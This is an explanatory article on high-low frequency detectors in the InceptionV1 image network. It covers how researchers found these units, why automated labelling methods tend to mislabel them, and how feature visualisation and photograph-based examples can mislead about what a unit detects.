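# High-Low Frequency Detectors in Image-Recognition Networks

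## What are high-low frequency detectors?

High-low frequency detectors are units in image-recognition networks that respond when one side of a small image patch contains fine detail and the other contains blurred or coarse content. For example, in a photograph of a hummingbird, the bird's head is in sharp focus, with a dense texture of tiny feathers, while the background is blurred into smooth areas of colour. A detector responds strongly at the boundary between the feathers and the background, provided that the change from detail to blur runs in the direction that detector is tuned to.

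In *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, Schubert, Voss and colleagues (2021) found that a photograph of a hummingbird is among those that most excite one high-low frequency detector. The same unit also responds to the latticework of a microphone against a blurred background and to the text of a watermark, so it can hardly be a bird detector. All these pictures contain an abrupt change in how fine the detail is.

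### Networks, units and weights

An image-recognition network takes in the pixel values of a picture and computes a score for each category on a fixed list, "hummingbird" for instance. It works in layers, and every layer computes new numbers from those of the layer before. The elements of a layer are its units, which many researchers call neurons. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant. If the sum comes out negative, the unit outputs zero instead. Engineers call this last rule a ReLU, short for rectified linear unit. With inputs x, weights w and a constant b, the whole calculation is:

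output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

An input with a positive weight excites the unit, and one with a negative weight inhibits it. Suppose a toy unit has two inputs, the brightness of the left half of a patch with weight +1 and the brightness of the right half with weight −1, and a constant of zero. A patch with brightness 5 on the left and 2 on the right gives an output of 3. The mirror image gives −3, which the ReLU turns into zero, and a uniform patch gives zero at any brightness. Two weights and a ReLU are therefore enough to detect patches that are brighter on the left.

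A real network gets its weights from training, which starts with random values and adjusts them in small steps, over a very large number of labelled photographs, until the scores mostly favour the correct label. Engineers choose the layers and their sizes, but not what each unit will detect, so researchers have to work that out afterwards.

In a convolutional network, each unit applies the same weights to a small window of inputs at every position in the image. This produces a grid of responses, high in some places and zero in others. Researchers count this as one unit, however many positions it is computed at. A unit's receptive field at a given position is the part of the image that can affect its response there. In the first layer, the receptive field is the size of the window. Receptive fields grow from layer to layer because a unit in a later layer combines many earlier responses, each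 of which depends on its own patch of the image.

### Spatial frequency

Spatial frequency is the number of times a pattern of light and dark repeats per unit of distance. Stripes that repeat every 4 pixels have a frequency of 0.25 cycles per pixel and look like fine hatching, while stripes that repeat every 40 pixels have a frequency of 0.025 cycles per pixel and look like broad, soft bands.

Blur removes high frequencies and leaves low ones almost untouched. A crude way to blur a picture is to replace every pixel with the average of four neighbouring pixels in a row. If the picture has stripes that repeat every 4 pixels along the row, each average covers one cycle, so light and dark cancel to an even grey. If smooth stripes repeat every 40 pixels, the four pixels are nearly equal, and the stripes lose less than 2 per cent of their contrast. An out-of-focus lens has much the same effect.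 A sharp region of a real photograph usually contains both high and low frequencies, and blurring it leaves only the low ones.

### InceptionV1

Most of what researchers know about high-low frequency detectors comes from one network. *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced it as GoogLeNet, but later papers mostly call it InceptionV1. It has 22 layers with weights and takes in colour images of 224 by 224 pixels. It was trained on a 1,000-category version of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Some of the categories are as similar as the Siberian husky and the Eskimo dog. InceptionV1 won the classification task of the 2014 ImageNet challenge, according to *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019). It is old and small by present standards, but its size made it attractive for this kind of research because a group of people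 could hope to study it unit by unit.

The early layers are, in order, conv2d0, conv2d1, conv2d2, mixed3a, mixed3b and mixed4a. The "mixed" layers apply windows of different widths in parallel and join the results. Between some layers, the network shrinks the grid by max pooling, which keeps only the largest response in each small neighbourhood.

| Layer | Grid of positions | Units | Largest receptive field (pixels) | Typical patterns |
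|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 112 × 112 | 64 | 7 | edges at one angle, colour contrasts |
| conv2d1 | 56 × 56 | 64 | 11 | edges, with some tolerance for their exact position |
| conv2d2 | 56 × 56 | 192 | 19 | short lines, tiny curves, simple textures |
| mixed3a | 28 × 28 | 256 | 59 | curves, small circles, changes in frequency |
| mixed3b | 28 × 28 | 480 | 91 | object boundaries, more complex curves |
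| mixed4a | 14 × 14 | 512 | 171 | larger and more complex shapes |

The grid sizes and unit counts are those that Szegedy and colleagues published. The receptive fields follow from the window widths by a formula that *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) derives:

receptive field = 1 + sum over all layers of (window width − 1) × (product of the strides of all earlier layers)

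The stride is the number of grid positions the window moves at each step. High-low frequency detectors belong to the part of mixed3a with windows 3 positions wide. The width of their receptive field is 1 pixel plus the pixels each layer adds. The first convolution has a window of 7 and adds 6 pixels. The first pooling step adds 4, conv2d2 adds 8 and the second pooling step adds 8. Neighbouring grid positions are then 8 pixels apart in the image, so the window of 3 in mixed3a adds 16. Windows one position wide add nothing. The total is 1 + 6 + 4 + 8 + 8 + 16 = 43 pixels.

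A high-low frequency detector in mixed3a works on a square at most 43 pixels wide, less than a fifth of the image's width. Half of this square has room for five cycles of stripes that repeat every 4 pixels, but for only one light or dark band of stripes that repeat every 40 pixels. At this scale, a low-frequency region may therefore look like a plain surface.

The 43 pixels are an upper limit on the region that can affect the response. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2017) showed that the influence of pixels in a receptive field falls off from the center in a bell curve, and that the region with a noticeable effect takes up only a fraction of the theoretical field. Detail near the edge of the square may therefore hardly affect the response.

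### The fifteen units

Schubert and colleagues found fifteen high-low frequency detectors among the 256 units of mixed3a. Researchers refer to each detector by its layer and number. The one that responds to the hummingbird is mixed3a 136, and others include mixed3a 70, 110 and 112.

Each of the fifteen units responds to a change from high to low frequency in one direction. One responds to high frequency on the left and low frequency on the right, another to high frequency at the top, and others to angles in between. A unit's polarity is which side must have the high frequency. Rotating a high-low pattern by 180 degrees swaps its fine and coarse sides, so a different unit is needed to detect it. The family therefore has to cover all 360 degrees, whereas line detectors need to cover only 180 because a line looks the same after half a turn. According to Schubert and colleagues, the fifteen units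 together do span the full circle.

*Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) describes such families as rotated copies of one feature. When the image is rotated, the response moves from one member of the family to another, a property called rotational equivariance. InceptionV1 has a comparable property for shifts by design, because a convolutional network applies every unit at every position, but the rotated copies arose in training without being built in.

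Four units in mixed4a (93, 245, 301 and 392) are also high-low frequency detectors. They respond to the same kind of change as the mixed3a units, but on a larger scale. The detailed published analysis covers the mixed3a family.

### How researchers found them

The name dates from March 2020, when Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), most of whom worked at OpenAI, published *Zoom In* in Distill, an online machine learning journal. The paper, the first in a series called Circuits, proposed that researchers study networks one unit and one connection at a time. It used high-low frequency detectors as its example of a feature that nobody would have guessed. The researchers admitted that the units had confused them at first, partly because everyday language has no word for the pattern.

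Later that year, members of the group sorted all 1,056 units in the first five layers, conv2d0 to mixed3b, into families by what they seemed to detect. They regarded some families as real and others as a matter of convenience. Ludwig Schubert, Chelsea Voss, Nick Cammarata, Gabriel Goh and Chris Olah published an article devoted to high-low frequency detectors on 27 January 2021. It covers how the detectors respond, how the network builds them and how later units use them, mainly as one of several cues for object boundaries.

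Two neuroscientists described very similar units under another name about eleven weeks before *Zoom In* came out. In a December 2019 preprint, *Artiphysiology reveals visual preferences underlying V4-like blur selectivity*, Entezari and Bair (2019) looked for blur-selective units in AlexNet, an older network with eight main layers. They started from a study in which some neurons in the visual cortex of macaque monkeys had responded more to blurred shapes than to sharp ones. Some of the blur-selective units they found in AlexNet responded best to a border between a blurred region and a sharply textured one, and they called these blur-contrast boundary units. They then looked through the preferred image patches of all 256 units in the network's second convolutional layer and judged that 36 were mainly of this type, though they noted that they had judged by eye and not by a numerical criterion.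 The Circuits researchers later gave the feature its present name and its first detailed analysis.

Interest has since spread to animals. In 2026, the Bernstein Network, a German association for computational neuroscience, reported on mouse neurons whose receptive fields have two parts with different preferred frequencies.

### Two claims behind the name

Calling a unit a high-low frequency detector implies that a difference in frequency between the two sides makes it respond, and that little else does. Evidence for one of these claims may be very weak evidence for the other. For example, Olah and colleagues describe a unit in mixed4e, a later layer of InceptionV1, that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. Someone who tested it only with pictures of cat faces would correctly find that they reliably excite it, but would be wrong to call it a cat face detector.

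To test whether frequency contrast excites the units, it is enough to present the contrast and measure the response. Photographs alone are a poor test, because the blurred background behind a sharp object tends to differ from it in brightness and colour as well. One AlexNet unit that Entezari and Bair examined preferred texture at the upper right and blur at the lower left. But its preferred patches also tended to run from light to dark across the same border, and the researchers thought brightness might play some part in the response.

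The claim that little else excites them is harder to support, since no one can try every possible image, so researchers have to settle for a weaker one. Olah and colleagues did this for curve detectors, a neighbouring family of units that respond to curved lines. They concluded that their evidence did not rule out some other stimulus, but that any such stimulus had to be rare or produce a weaker response. The later Distill article *Curve Detectors* supports this with a count of what the images show at different response strengths, including weak ones. For high-low frequency detectors, the rival explanations are fairly specific. The unit might respond to fine texture anywhere in its receptive field, or to a step in brightness or colour, and either kind of unit would pass many casual tests.

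## Why are these units hard to guess and hard to describe?

High-low frequency detectors surprised Schubert and colleagues, who contrast them with curve detectors. Anyone would probably predict that an image-recognition network detects curves, because neuroscientists had already found curve detectors in animal brains, it is easy to imagine how a network could build a curve from short edges, and curves are useful for recognising shapes. Nothing comparable pointed to high-low frequency detectors in advance. The researchers found them by going through the early layers systematically, and a search for expected features would probably have missed them.

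These units are hard to describe even after researchers have found them, because they detect a relation between two regions, a change from fine to coarse detail. Unlike fur, this change has no look of its own. For example, one unit responds both to a hummingbird's feathers against a blurred background and to the brushed metal of an MP3 player beside its shiny screen, which share no object or material. English has words for each side, such as "grainy" and "smooth", but none for the change between them. The closest term is "bokeh", which photographers use for the look of the out-of-focus part of a picture, but it covers only one side.

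In photographs, the relation between high and low frequencies also tends to appear alongside something that does have a name. The hummingbird patch contains feathers, blur and the outline of a bird. Any of these would be a reasonable label, and most would also fit several other pictures that strongly activate the unit. Olah and colleagues noticed a similar problem in debates about what networks detect, where people lack clear language to distinguish an object detector from a texture detector that merely correlates with an object.

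### Five near misses

To show that a label is wrong, a researcher needs an image for which the wrong label and the right one predict different responses. If a high-low frequency detector responds most strongly when the fine detail is on the left, each image in the table should activate a similar kind of detector but barely activate this one. These predictions follow from the definitions, not from measurements.

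| Similar detector | What it responds to | Image on which the two disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Luminance edge | a step from dark to light | plain dark grey on the left, plain light grey on the right |
| Colour contrast | one colour beside another | smooth red on the left, smooth green of equal brightness on the right |
| Texture | a fine pattern anywhere in the patch | a plain surface on the left, woven cloth on the right |
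| Blur | a lack of fine detail | an out-of-focus wall that fills the whole patch |
| Object boundary | the end of one object and the start of another | a smooth green apple in front of a smooth red one |

The reverse test for a luminance edge uses fine black and white stripes on the left and an even grey on the right. If the stripes have brightness 0 and 10 and the grey has brightness 5, both halves have the same average brightness. A unit that subtracts the right half's brightness from the left's gives zero, while the high-low frequency detector should respond strongly. An edge detector with a narrow window is harder to rule out because it can respond to the edges of each stripe. But if stripes fill the whole patch, it should respond at least as much as before, while the high-low frequency detector should respond much less.

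The most useful way to distinguish a high-low frequency detector from a texture or blur detector is to compare its responses to a patch and the patch's mirror image. Both images contain the same amount of fine detail and blur, so a texture or blur detector should respond about equally to them, while a high-low frequency detector should respond to only one.

Object boundary detectors are the hardest to distinguish from high-low frequency detectors. In InceptionV1, they take input from high-low frequency detectors as well as from edge and colour contrast detectors, so many photographs excite both kinds of unit. To tell them apart, Schubert and colleagues rely on cases where the frequency changes but no object ends, such as where the metal of the MP3 player meets its screen.

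### Matching units to a list of concepts

It takes a long time to think up such tests for every unit, so researchers have tried to automate the naming. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, compared units with a fixed list of 1,197 concepts, which range from scenes and objects to textures and colours. They used a collection of images called Broden, in which most labels apply to individual pixels, so that it is known which part of a picture shows a cat or a lamp. Their method has three steps:

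1. Find the response level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of all positions in all images.
2. Enlarge the unit's grid of responses to the size of the image and mark the region above that level.
3. Compare the marked region with the labelled region for every concept.

The comparison uses a score called intersection over union, or IoU, with the pixels counted over the whole collection:

IoU = pixels in both regions ÷ pixels in at least one region

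The concept with the highest score becomes the unit's label if the score is above 0.04, which is a low threshold. Suppose a unit's marked regions cover 1,000 pixels and the regions labelled "cat" cover 1,500, with 100 pixels in common. The score is 100 ÷ 2,400, or about 0.042, so the unit counts as a cat detector even though 90 per cent of its marked area is not cat. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises the threshold as surprisingly low and unexplained, and points out that even the best examples Bau and colleagues show reach only about 30 per cent. It adds that a match does not show that the network uses the unit to recognise the concept.

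The Circuits researchers ran into this problem when they sorted InceptionV1's early units in 2020. Network Dissection's best match for unit 372 in mixed3b was "cat", but the unit appears to detect whiskers that point left. The label is easy to believe because cats have whiskers. Many other units in the layer looked like curve or boundary detectors, but Network Dissection matched them weakly to something else, often to objects that such an early layer is unlikely to recognise.

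High-low frequency detectors would score badly because of Broden's labels, which include no concept for a change in frequency. The texture labels apply to whole images, so they do not mark where a texture stops. When Bau and colleagues merged labels from several older collections, they also dropped distinctions such as "left" and "top", which are needed to describe these units. They acknowledged that a unit would score badly if it matched an understandable concept that Broden lacked.

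Human raters also judged the labels for a version of AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. Among the units that people could interpret, raters accepted the automatic label for 71 per cent in the last convolutional layer but only 37 per cent in the first. They accepted labels written by humans for 91 per cent in the last layer and 82 per cent in the first. The list of automatic labels therefore lacked suitable words for most of these early units, even though people had them.

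Someone who already knows about the feature can add it to the list. *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023) did much the same by treating "high-low frequency" as a labelled concept and training probes, small classifiers that read the activity of one layer, to recognise it. The probes did best on intermediate layers, which fits where Schubert and colleagues found the detectors. But a probe can only detect a feature that someone has already defined, so it could not have discovered this one.

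### Free descriptions

Later systems do not need a fixed list. Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, introduced MILAN, which writes a phrase for each unit. They represented a unit by 15 images that excite it strongly, with the responsible regions marked, and asked three people to describe what those regions had in common. They did this for about 20,000 units in seven networks and trained a captioning model on the answers. For a new unit with marked regions E, MILAN picks the description d with the highest value of

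log p(d | E) − 0.2 × log p(d)

The first term is high if a person would likely describe these regions with d. The second lowers the score of phrases that people would use for almost any unit.

MILAN's descriptions can express relations. For example, "the top boundaries of horizontal objects" includes both a boundary and a direction. Hernandez and colleagues compared MILAN's descriptions with human ones using BERTScore, which measures how close two texts are in meaning. On four networks not used to train MILAN, it scored between 0.31 and 0.38, while Network Dissection scored between 0.21 and 0.25. These scores are averages over all kinds of units, so they do not show how well MILAN describes relations. The researchers also counted prepositions as a rough sign that a description is relational, and found the largest share of units with relational descriptions in the middle layers of another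 network, ResNet-18. Deleting the units with the most prepositions in their descriptions reduced the network's accuracy faster than deleting units at random. Relational units thus seem to matter for accuracy, so a labelling system that misses them has a serious gap.

MILAN is known to make the kinds of errors that could hide a high-low frequency detector. It described a unit for sea life as "similar color patterns", and it sometimes describes the surroundings instead of the marked region. Its training data include units from all five convolutional layers of AlexNet, and Schubert and colleagues found high-low frequency detectors in the second layer. Some of the paid annotators may therefore have described such a unit without knowing it.

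Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, labeled units without human annotation. They used CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, to measure how well each of 20,000 common English words fits each picture in a large set. They then recorded a unit's average response to each picture and gave the unit the word that best fits the pictures it responds to. Averaging over all positions discards where in the picture the unit responded. Oikarinen and Weng call this their main limitation and say that it causes difficulties with low-level concepts. One first-layer unit that probably detects stripes got the label "zebra", and one that probably detects blue got "underwater", a mistake that human annotators also made.

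Two evaluators judged how well the words described the ten images that most strongly activated each unit. In ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, the average score was 0.815 out of 1 in the first layer, 0.550 at the end of the second block of layers and 0.695 at the end of the fourth. The second block is roughly where Schubert and colleagues found high-low frequency detectors in a related network. A larger crowdsourced study found the low point one block later, but by a very small margin. Such ratings are less reliable when a wrong label is plausible. For example, "zebra" fits a set of zebra pictures very well even if the unit only detects stripes.

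Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, described units in free text instead of single words, using a method that needs no labelled training data. Their descriptions were more than twice as likely to be chosen as the best for a unit as those of the strongest earlier method. This result only compares methods, so the description chosen as best can still be wrong.

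Newer language models do not solve the problem if their input lacks the relevant information. In one set-up in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), a language model receives a caption for each image patch instead of the patch itself, along with the strength of the response to that patch. If a caption describes a close-up of a bird's feathers but leaves out the smooth background beside them, no model can recover the relation between the two. Showing the model where a unit's activity comes from seems to help. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) reports early results in which the descriptions' F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, rose by about 0.2 when the describing model also saw heatmaps of the network's attention.

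### Systems that run their own tests

The team behind MILAN came to regard one-step labelling as insufficient. On the project page of *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, they write that such methods mainly generate hypotheses, cover a limited set of inputs and are often imprecise. Their alternative, MAIA (Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024), is built on a model that handles both images and text. MAIA writes and runs programs that find the images that most excite a unit, generate new ones and edit them. It then revises its hypothesis based on the unit's responses. In principle, it could therefore mirror the hummingbird patch, or replace the feathers with another fine texture, and check how the unit responds.

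*Beyond Top Activations* (2025) ran MAIA on 100 random units in a late layer of each of two networks. This cost about $65 for one network, where about 10 units got no description on the first run, and $116 for the other, where about 20 got none. *AnyBottle* (2026) calls the method impractical for thousands of features but affordable for a handful. At the 2025 prices, the fifteen units in mixed3a would cost between $10 and $17, so money can hardly be the obstacle to describing them. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) has extended the approach to neurons in monkey visual cortex, including early areas whose cells respond to simple features.

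No one seems to have published a test of MILAN, CLIP-Dissect, MAIA or their successors on high-low frequency detectors. These units would make a good test because what they detect is known but easy to misdescribe. A fair test would require a system to work out the answer from the units' responses, not recall it from the Distill articles, which have been online for years and could be in its training data.

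### Are features without names out of reach?

Schubert and colleagues present the units as an answer to the worry that their approach may explain only features people already recognise, such as edges and dog heads. This would be a serious limitation if networks mostly use features that people do not. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of the field, argues that reverse engineering is necessary because AI and humans use different representations. High-low frequency detectors are a counterexample to the claim that only familiar features can be understood.

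Schubert and colleagues claim only that "at least somewhat unintuitive features" can be understood, and high-low frequency detectors support that claim. They are much weaker evidence that most unfamiliar features can be. Olah and colleagues found the units "simple and elegant" once they understood them. Other puzzling units may also turn out to be simple once someone finds the right description, but researchers may have understood these ones because they were simple. The units are close to the pixels and respond to a small patch of the image. They had no name, but one sentence about spatial frequency, a concept that vision scientists already had, is enough to describe them. A unit deep in a network might respond to something that people have neither a name for nor the concepts to describe.

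The features that remain obscure are also hard to count. Oikarinen and Weng estimated that 20 to 30 per cent of the units in their two networks have no simple explanation. But they mostly looked for single-word explanations, so they might have counted a high-low frequency detector among those units too.

Olah and colleagues acknowledge that many units are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Their example is a unit in mixed4e that responds to cats and cars. Feature visualisation (images optimised to excite the unit) shows whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate patterns, and the researchers conclude that no subtle shared feature connects them. The unit at first looks much like a high-low frequency detector, because the pictures that excite either one seem to have nothing in common, but the hummingbird, the microphone and the watermark do share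 a property.

Polysemantic units also make connections harder to interpret. If a unit with five meanings feeds into another with five, a single weight stands for 25 possible connections. Olah and colleagues suspect that networks mix meanings in this way, which is called superposition, because it saves units. In InceptionV1, for example, mixed4c has a unit that detects cars, but the next layer spreads the car signal over several units that mainly detect dogs. As long as cars and dogs rarely appear together, later layers can still separate the two signals.

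Researchers have since turned to sparse autoencoders, which search for combinations of units, each combination having one meaning. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) compared 100 random units with 100 such combinations in a pilot test with automated scoring. It rated 28 per cent of the units and 74 per cent of the combinations as interpretable. The test was small and used generated images, but it suggests that many individual units have no single description, however large the vocabulary.

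## What do the images that excite the units most strongly show?

A natural way to find out what a unit detects is to look at the images that excite it most strongly. Researchers can generate such images, which is called feature visualisation, or search a large collection of photographs for them, in which case the photographs they find are called dataset examples. Schubert and colleagues used both methods on high-low frequency detectors.

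### How feature visualisation works

Training adjusts a network's weights to suit the images, whereas feature visualisation keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels. If f(x) is a unit's response to an image x, the aim is to find

x* = the image x with the highest f(x)

No one can try every image, so the computer starts with random noise and improves it in small steps. At each step, it calculates the gradient, which shows how much the response would rise or fall if each pixel became slightly brighter. It then changes all the pixels accordingly:

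x ← x + η × (gradient of f at x)

The number η is the step size. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) gives both formulas and credits the method to Erhan and colleagues, who published it in 2009.

Suppose a toy unit subtracts the brightness of a patch's right half from that of its left half. The gradient is +1 for the left and −1 for the right. With starting brightnesses of 3 and 2 and a step size of 0.5, the first step gives 3.5 and 1.5 and the second gives 4 and 1, so the response rises from 1 to 2 to 3. The search ends with white beside black, even though the unit also responds to light grey beside dark grey. In a real network, the gradient changes with the image, so different starting noise can lead to different results. Some of these are only local maxima, meaning that no small change would increase the response but a very different image might.

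Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) found in *Feature Visualization* that this basic form of the method mostly produces noise, with meaningless fine patterns that the network still responds to strongly. They do not fully understand why, but they suspect that the cause is the steps where a network shrinks its grid, because these create checkerboard patterns in the gradient. InceptionV1 has three such steps before the end of mixed3a.

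Researchers therefore add constraints, known as regularisation. One is to change the image slightly at random before each step, so that only patterns that still excite the unit after the changes can build up. The 2017 recipe shifts the image by up to 16 pixels, rescales it by up to 5 per cent, rotates it by up to 5 degrees and shifts it again by up to 8 pixels, at each of 2,560 steps. Another is to penalise fine detail directly, for example by blurring the image after each step.

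### Generating several different images

A unit may respond to several kinds of pattern, but ordinary feature visualisation tends to find only one of them. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert therefore generate several images at once and reward differences between them. To compare images, they use a Gram matrix, a table with an entry for every pair of units i and j in a layer:

G(i, j) = sum over all positions of (response of i × response of j)

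An entry is high if both units respond strongly at the same positions. The matrix shows which patterns occur together, but not where in the image they occur. The diversity term compares the matrices of all pairs of images a and b by cosine similarity, which here runs from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (the same proportions throughout):

D = − sum over all pairs a ≠ b of cosine similarity(G of a, G of b)

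The computer then maximises the responses and the diversity term together:

f(x₁) + f(x₂) + … + f(xₙ) + λ × D

The number λ sets how much weaker the response to the images may be in exchange for more variety among them. The similarity of two images is 0 if one excites only unit 1 and the other only unit 2, and close to 1 if the second repeats the first one's pattern in another place. The term therefore rewards new textures much more than new arrangements.

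The extra images can correct a mistaken first impression. For a unit in mixed4a, ordinary feature visualisation gave an image that looked like the top of a dog's head. The diverse images included some without eyes and one with edges that curved the other way, so *Feature Visualization* concludes that the unit mostly responds to fur texture. But requiring the images to differ can also add details unrelated to the unit, such as stray eyes.

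Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018) developed a similar method at about the same time in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*. They reward increases in the smallest distance between any two images in the batch, measured as the difference between the responses that the images produce in the preceding layer. The average distance would be a poor choice because it can be large even when the batch contains only two different images. For example, if a unit responds equally to stripes in any position, half of the images could settle on one position and half on the opposite one.

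The researchers applied the method to VGG-19, a network with 19 layers, and kept the average response above 90 per cent of the maximum. In one early layer with 256 units, they could still increase the smallest distance between images by a factor of 2 to 100. Simply restarting the search from new noise missed much of this variety. A network with random weights allowed much less variety, so training must have produced the units' tolerance for differences between images. Some units responded to a texture wherever its lines fell, while others needed a shape in a particular place but tolerated small distortions. Texture units were much rarer in ResNet-50.

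Cadena and colleagues also warn against maximising a unit's average response over its whole grid, as *Feature Visualization* mostly does. One of their units responded to a circular pattern at the upper right with rays towards the lower left, but the image made for the whole grid looked like a field of slanted edges. Images for a high-low frequency detector could mislead in a similar way. The detector needs only a single border between fine and coarse detail to respond at one position, but an image that excites it at many positions needs many such borders. That image would probably show alternating bands, and half of the borders between them would have the wrong polarity.

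### What the generated images show

The images for the fifteen units in mixed3a show a fine pattern on one side and a coarse one on the other, separated by a border whose angle varies between units. Schubert and colleagues also generated a diverse set of images for mixed3a 136, the unit that responds to the hummingbird. The textures varied, but the frequency contrast appeared in every image. The researchers were "reasonably confident" that a sensitivity to other patterns would have shown up in this set.

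How much this rules out depends on λ. If λ lets the response fall only a tenth below the maximum, a pattern that produces half the maximum will never appear. The diverse images are therefore good evidence that no very different pattern excites the unit about as strongly, but they do not show which patterns excite it moderately.

Schubert and colleagues suspect that the fine side contains only greens and magentas because the earlier units that detect fine detail have a slight colour preference, not because the unit is a colour detector. Other patterns appear along the border. The researchers think these probably lie outside the unit's effective receptive field, the central part of the receptive field where pixels have a noticeable influence. If so, the diversity term could have created them, since it covers the whole image and can change pixels that hardly affect the unit. Erasing the patterns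 and measuring the response again would be a simple test.

Schubert and colleagues argue that feature visualisation establishes a causal link because, in the basic method, a pixel changes from its starting noise only if the change makes the unit respond more strongly. With regularisation and a diversity term, a pixel can also change because of a penalty or because another image in the batch looks too similar. The finished image as a whole still excites the unit strongly, but not every part of it necessarily contributes.

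### A method that alters frequencies

For most features, a technique that suppresses fine noise is merely helpful. For high-low frequency detectors, it interferes with the very property that the images are supposed to demonstrate. All the usual remedies for noise affect frequencies in some way:

| Remedy | Effect on the image |
|---|---|
| Blur, or a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels | weakens all fine detail, including detail to which the unit responds |
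| Random shifts, rotations and rescaling | weaken fine patterns whose exact position matters |
| Smaller steps for high frequencies | make fine detail build up more slowly |
| A model of what photographs look like | adds typical properties of photographs, perhaps including blurred backgrounds |

Frequency scaling and rotation can both strongly favour coarse stripes over fine ones. Cadena and colleagues divide each part of the gradient by the square root of its frequency. Stripes that repeat every 4 pixels have ten times the frequency of stripes that repeat every 40, so they build up about 3.2 times more slowly if the gradient is otherwise equal. Rotating the image by 5 degrees moves a point 20 pixels from the centre by about 1.7 pixels. This is over 40 per cent of a cycle for the fine stripes, enough to put light nearly where dark was, but only about 4 per cent for the coarse ones.

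These remedies suppress fine detail, so they are very unlikely to have created the fine side of the images, but they may have created the coarse side. Suppose a unit responds to fine texture on the left and is unaffected by the right. The gradient adds texture on the left but is zero on the right, where a blur or penalty smooths away the starting noise. The resulting image has detail on only one side, like the image for a high-low frequency detector.

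The easiest control is to compare other units visualised with the same settings. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert published images for every unit of the network, and Schubert and colleagues counted only fifteen of the 256 units in mixed3a as high-low frequency detectors, so the method does not impose the pattern on every unit. Visualising units in a network with random weights, which Cadena and colleagues used as a control for their own claim, would show what the architecture produces without training. Neither comparison rules out a unit that responds to texture on one side only.

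A better control for this possibility is to start the optimization with fine texture on both sides and apply no frequency penalty. If the unit doesn't respond to the right side, optimization would leave the texture there unchanged, but for a high-low frequency detector it should smooth the texture out. Researchers could also take a finished image, replace its coarse half with fine texture and measure the response. An unchanged response would mean the coarse half was irrelevant, while a sharp drop would mean that fine detail on that side inhibits the unit.

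Researchers can also fix the total amount of each frequency in advance. A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves, each with a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (the position of its crests). *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) introduces MACO, which sets the magnitudes to their average in natural images and changes only the phases. The search can then move fine detail but not change its total amount. If detail still gathered on one side, a frequency penalty could not be the reason. However, optimizing for a unit that responds only to texture on the left would also move detail to the left, so MACO cannot replace the test with the edited half. In experiments on InceptionV1 that started from photographs, *Feature Accentuation* (2024) also found that MACO produced slightly noisier images with less contrast.

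Schubert and colleagues report none of these controls. They rely on photographs and on artificial test patterns. In the test patterns, the experimenter sets the frequency of each side and no search can alter it.

*Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that a search without constraints still often produces high-frequency artefacts, and uses the random transformations from 2017 to reduce them. *SALVE* (2025) combines such transformations with a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* warns that hand-designed constraints may introduce biases and proposes a new way to keep the images natural. This might help with most features, but photographs often show a sharp object against a blurred background. If the method adds blur for that reason, a one-sided texture unit could again look like a high-low frequency detector.

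### The photographs that excite mixed3a 136

Dataset examples avoid these artefacts because no one optimises them. To find them, researchers run a large set of photographs through the network, record the unit's response at every position, and cut out the patches with the highest responses. Cropping matters for early units because a square of 43 by 43 pixels covers less than 4 per cent of InceptionV1's input image. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) makes the same point about a newer type of network. Its early features often respond to only a few patches of an image, sometimes just one, so a viewer learns very little from the whole image.

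The image patches that most strongly excite mixed3a 136 come from InceptionV1's training photographs. Many show a textured object in focus against a blurred background, such as a microphone, a hummingbird or the small rubber dots on a ThinkPad's pointing stick. Others show the border between an MP3 player's metal and its screen, or the text of a watermark, so "boundary detector" describes the unit less well than "high-low frequency detector".

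The metal and the screen belong to the same object, but the screen could also be considered a separate object, or at least a separate surface. The watermark is a clearer example, because someone added the text to the photograph afterwards. The edge of the text separates fine detail from a smoother area, but it is not the edge of anything in the scene.

These two examples show that the unit can respond strongly without an object boundary, but not how it responds to a boundary without a change in frequency, such as the edge of one smooth apple in front of another. If Schubert and colleagues are right, patches with such boundaries excite the unit weakly or not at all, so they would never appear among its top examples. To find them, researchers would have to look for boundaries first and then check the unit's responses.

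Another weakness of photographs is that a sharp object often differs from its background in brightness or colour as well. *Feature Visualization* presents such coincidences as the main reason to generate images, since a search can separate what causes a response from what merely accompanies it. Photographs, in turn, help to check whether a pattern in the generated images is an artefact of the search. Even together, the two methods might not rule out the one-sided texture unit, whose top photographs could have blurred backgrounds simply because so many photographs do.

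### Weaker responses

Top examples show only a tiny part of a unit's behaviour. Mixed3a has a grid of 28 by 28 positions, so a million photographs give 784 million responses per unit, and a page of top patches may show a few dozen of them. A unit could respond strongly to frequency contrast and more weakly to something else, and the page would show only the frequency contrast.

Members of the Circuits group dealt with this problem in their study of curve detectors. They divided the responses of one unit, mixed3b 379, into bands of equal width and picked the same number of images at random from each band. One researcher then sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly the unit had responded. His categories were curves at the right angle, imperfect curves, curves at a clearly different angle and images without a curve.

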